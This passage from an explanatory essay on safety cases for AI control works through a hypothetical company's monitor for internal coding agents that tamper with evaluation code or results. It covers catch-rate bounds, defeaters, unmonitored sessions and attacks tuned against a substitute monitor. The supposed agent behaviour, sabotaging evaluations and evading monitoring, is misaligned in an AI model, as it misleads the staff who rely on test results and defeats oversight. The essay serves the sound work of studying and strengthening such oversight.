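| The flag reaches a reviewer | 99 of 114 | 80% |
| The reviewer escalates it correctly and in time | 95 of 99 | 90% |

The end-to-end catch rate is then at least

$$0.95\times0.90\times0.80\times0.90 = 0.6156$$

or about 62%. In the claim itself Norbury should write 61%, because rounding a lower bound up would overstate it.

If each of the four bounds has 95% confidence, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 20%, so all four hold together with at least 80% confidence, however their errors are related. To have 95% confidence in the product, Norbury would need 98.75% confidence in each bound, and the bounds calculated from tests would be lower.

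The first bound differs from the others because no sample supports its 95% confidence. That figure is a judgment about unread activity, and Norbury has to defend it separately.

Counting only the final outcome would have given a higher lower bound. Of the 120 attacks, 95 ended in a correct and timely report, which gives a lower bound of 72% for the last three stages together. Multiplying this by the first stage's bound of 95% gives about 68%, with at least 90% confidence because only two bounds are involved. The four-stage calculation gives a lower figure because it allows for bad luck at each stage separately. Norbury shouldn't switch methods after seeing which gives the higher number, but it can choose the direct count for its next test. The stage-by-stage results are still useful for deciding what to fix. The filter between the monitor and the reviewers lost 15 of the 25 missed attacks,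 so fixing it should come before buying a better monitor.

The catch rate also determines how many attempts an empty incident log can rule out. If each attempt has at least a 61.56% chance of being caught, independently of the others, the chance that three attempts all go uncaught is at most 5.7%, and for four attempts it is at most 2.2%. A quarter without a confirmed attempt is therefore good evidence against four or more attempts, but by the usual 5% standard it can't rule out three.

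Norbury's revised claim might read:

> Until March 31, 2027, when our internal coding agents attempt to tamper with evaluation code or results, our pipeline will correctly report at least 61% of the attempts to the on-call engineer within four hours. This applies to agent model N4 on our main cluster, with monitor version 7 and a threshold of 70. We tested 120 independent attacks written by a prompted model that had practised against a substitute monitor. We have at least 80% confidence in the 61% bound, assuming that tampering is at most five times as frequent in the 1% of activity we do not read as in the rest. The claim excludes other kinds of sabotage, agents trained to evade monitoring and agents that know our monitor's instructions. We will withdraw it if the agent model, monitor, filter or threshold changes, or if fewer than 33 of the 50 attacks we plant each month reach the engineer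 as required.

The limit of 33 comes from multiplying the bounds for the last three stages, which gives about 65%. The end date would let embedded evaluators re-examine the claim in the quarterly reports that GovAI recommends.

### Listing what could make the claim false

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, could be wrong. Assurance engineers look for defeaters by going through the argument piece by piece. They ask whether the claim could be false despite the evidence, whether the evidence itself is faulty, and whether sound evidence might fail to support the conclusion. They record each defeater beside the part of the argument it threatens, investigate it, and then look for weaknesses in their answer to it.

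The practice resembles a hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a way to track hazards and assign the work of reducing them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their AI evaluations. Examples include the assumptions that threat modelling is complete, that test tasks are valid stand-ins for real ones, and that enough effort went into bringing out the model's abilities. They thought developers could not yet justify many such assumptions well, so an honest list will usually include some that still need better justification.

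Norbury's list might begin like this:

| Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the 120 attacks are near-copies | Another team compares them and finds no shared templates | Answered |
| An AI labelled the attacks and has the same blind spots as the monitor | A script checks whether each attack changed the evaluation or its result | Answered |
| The attackers mention a "side task", which gives them away | Norbury removes these remarks and repeats the test | Open until the results arrive |
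| Reviewers knew that a test was under way | Norbury repeats the test without warning them | Open until the results arrive |
| Tampering is more than five times as frequent in unread activity | Norbury has no way to measure this | Unanswered |

Labelling is often harder than it is here. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) explains that when a program can't check for a failure, developers use other monitors to label the data, so they need a good monitor in order to build one. Apollo tries to avoid this circularity by giving the labelling monitor extra information, such as the attacker's strategy, and far more computing time. Even so, in a later comparison of AI models as monitors, Apollo warned readers to treat the scores as agreement with its labelling process rather than as absolute truth. Norbury can avoid the circularity for altered test results, but probably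 not for an agent that quietly does poor research.

If a retest confirms a defeater, Norbury has to change the claim. Suppose that without the side-task remarks the monitor flags only 102 of the 120 attacks, or 85%. The 90% bound is wrong, and Norbury must recalculate the product rather than keep the 61% and mention the new result in a note.

Testing the monitor can't answer the last defeater, because the doubt concerns sessions the monitor doesn't read. Suppose most of these sessions involve confidential legal and personnel files. Norbury could remove the problem by denying those sessions access to evaluation code. If it can't do that, it could limit the claim to activity the monitor reads, where the bound is 64%, and argue separately about the rest.

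The claim could also include how much the bound depends on the assumption. If tampering were 20 times as frequent in the unread sessions, the bound would fall from 61% to about 54%, and at 100 times it would be about 32%. With no limit on the ratio, there would be no useful bound.

Some doubt may still remain. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established safety practice, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British regulatory principle "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Norbury's risk owner would have to sign a statement that includes the unanswered defeater. An owner who can't accept it should refuse any decision that depends on the 61%, such as giving the agents wider access.

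### Is a number more honest than a rating?

GovAI wants companies to publish percentages for several stages of monitoring. Anthropic's risk reports instead give overall ratings such as "low", with reasons. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* would allow a report to collect the evidence without stating any level of risk.

The main objection to numbers is false precision. Norbury's 61% includes a guess about unread sessions, but a reader who remembers only the number will take it for a measurement. Feakins and colleagues note that most safety-case analysis for frontier AI is qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for systems this uncertain. They also point to a problem with calculating risk as probability times severity. If the possible harm is human extinction, its severity seems infinite, so even a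 negligible probability produces an infinite risk.

Evidence can rarely contradict a rating, whereas the monthly test can show that the 61% figure is wrong. Norbury could rate its monitoring "good" and keep that rating after its catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, and two readers might disagree about whether 60% was good in the first place.

Safety integrity levels, used in other industries, combine the two forms. Engineers assess the risk, then set a target level and work out how much risk reduction it requires. Feakins and colleagues think comparable standards could help AI developers, although safety engineers have long had reservations about these levels. With a target, the exact catch rate matters less. Suppose Norbury's decision requires it to catch at least half of all tampering. By its own bounds, Norbury meets that target unless tampering is more than about 29 times as frequent in the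 unread sessions as in the read ones. Reviewers can discuss whether a ratio that high is plausible without knowing the exact ratio.

The claim should therefore give numbers wherever Norbury has counted something, and reasons and a range for the judgment about unread activity. A single rating would hide which parts rest on counts and which on judgment.

### What a claim about the monitor leaves out

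Some assurance researchers think AI developers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the engineering that normally comes before it. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases focus on the moment of deployment, when a developer reports that its tests found no serious problem. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds into them are only one part of the argument for their safety.

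Norbury's claim has this weakness. A hazard analysis would start from the harmful event, in which staff release a dangerous model because an agent altered its test results. Engineers would first try to eliminate the hazard, perhaps by taking away the agents' permission to edit scoring code. If the agents needed that permission, the engineers would try to make the harm less likely or less severe, for example by having a separate team repeat the most important evaluations. They would ask what the monitor must catch only after taking these steps. Norbury started with the monitor, and may have spent months improving a detection rate that a change of permissions would have made much less important.

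In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) also object that work on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, which they consider essential, mostly studies the model apart from any particular use. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument connects claims about the model to claims about the wider system and the people in it, and weighs safety against other values such as privacy. At Norbury, such an argument would cover the reviewers and the decision not to monitor confidential sessions, which protects employees' privacy but makes the system somewhat less safe. Habli and colleagues warn that people can't oversee an AI properly in an organisation where they don't feel safe disagreeing with it. A reviewer who hesitates to overrule an AI-written summary would lower the last factor in Norbury's calculation, and a test with reviewers who expect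 an attack might not reveal that hesitation.

Developers can reply that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to analyse the whole system around each one. This defence is reasonable for a model sold to millions of customers, but much weaker for internal agents, because the developer chooses their tools, permissions and reviewers. Developers can also reply that practice is already changing. For example, OpenAI's guidelines for safety documentation apply during training, long before deployment.

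The older methods also lack strong proof. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and say that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. This is a reason to test the method on AI. Hazard analysis is still worth doing, because it can reveal a simple fix, like the change of permissions, whether or not the final document persuades anyone.

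### Does arguing for safety bias the author?

Redwood Research worries that writing a safety case pressures researchers to argue that a model is safe. The pressure is worse if the company would go ahead anyway, because the document then serves only to make the company look good. Redwood prefers a risk report that presents the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Feakins and colleagues recognize this criticism as an old concern in their own field, "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its authors already believe, as happened with the Nimrod.

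The strongest counterargument, which Redwood Research discusses, is about the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, a risk report may find "no compelling evidence" of danger, which sounds like permission to continue, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop because the company can't show that its system is safe. Redwood agrees that the burden should fall on developers but expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases, and expects that pointing out the flaws wouldn't be enough to trigger strong action.

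Changing the title may not help much either. A commenter on the post doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors write more about extreme dangers. Writing a safety case can also improve its authors' thinking. Bowman reports that, after exercises with hypothetical models, preparing a case for models already in use changed his team's focus "quite dramatically" and usefully, because they had to work out what security and evidence they really had.

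Redwood Research suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report and have it criticised there. For Norbury, this would mean giving the list of defeaters to people who did not write the claim and whose careers don't depend on its approval. They would decide when a defeater counts as answered, and any unanswered defeaters would appear in the report directly below the 61%.
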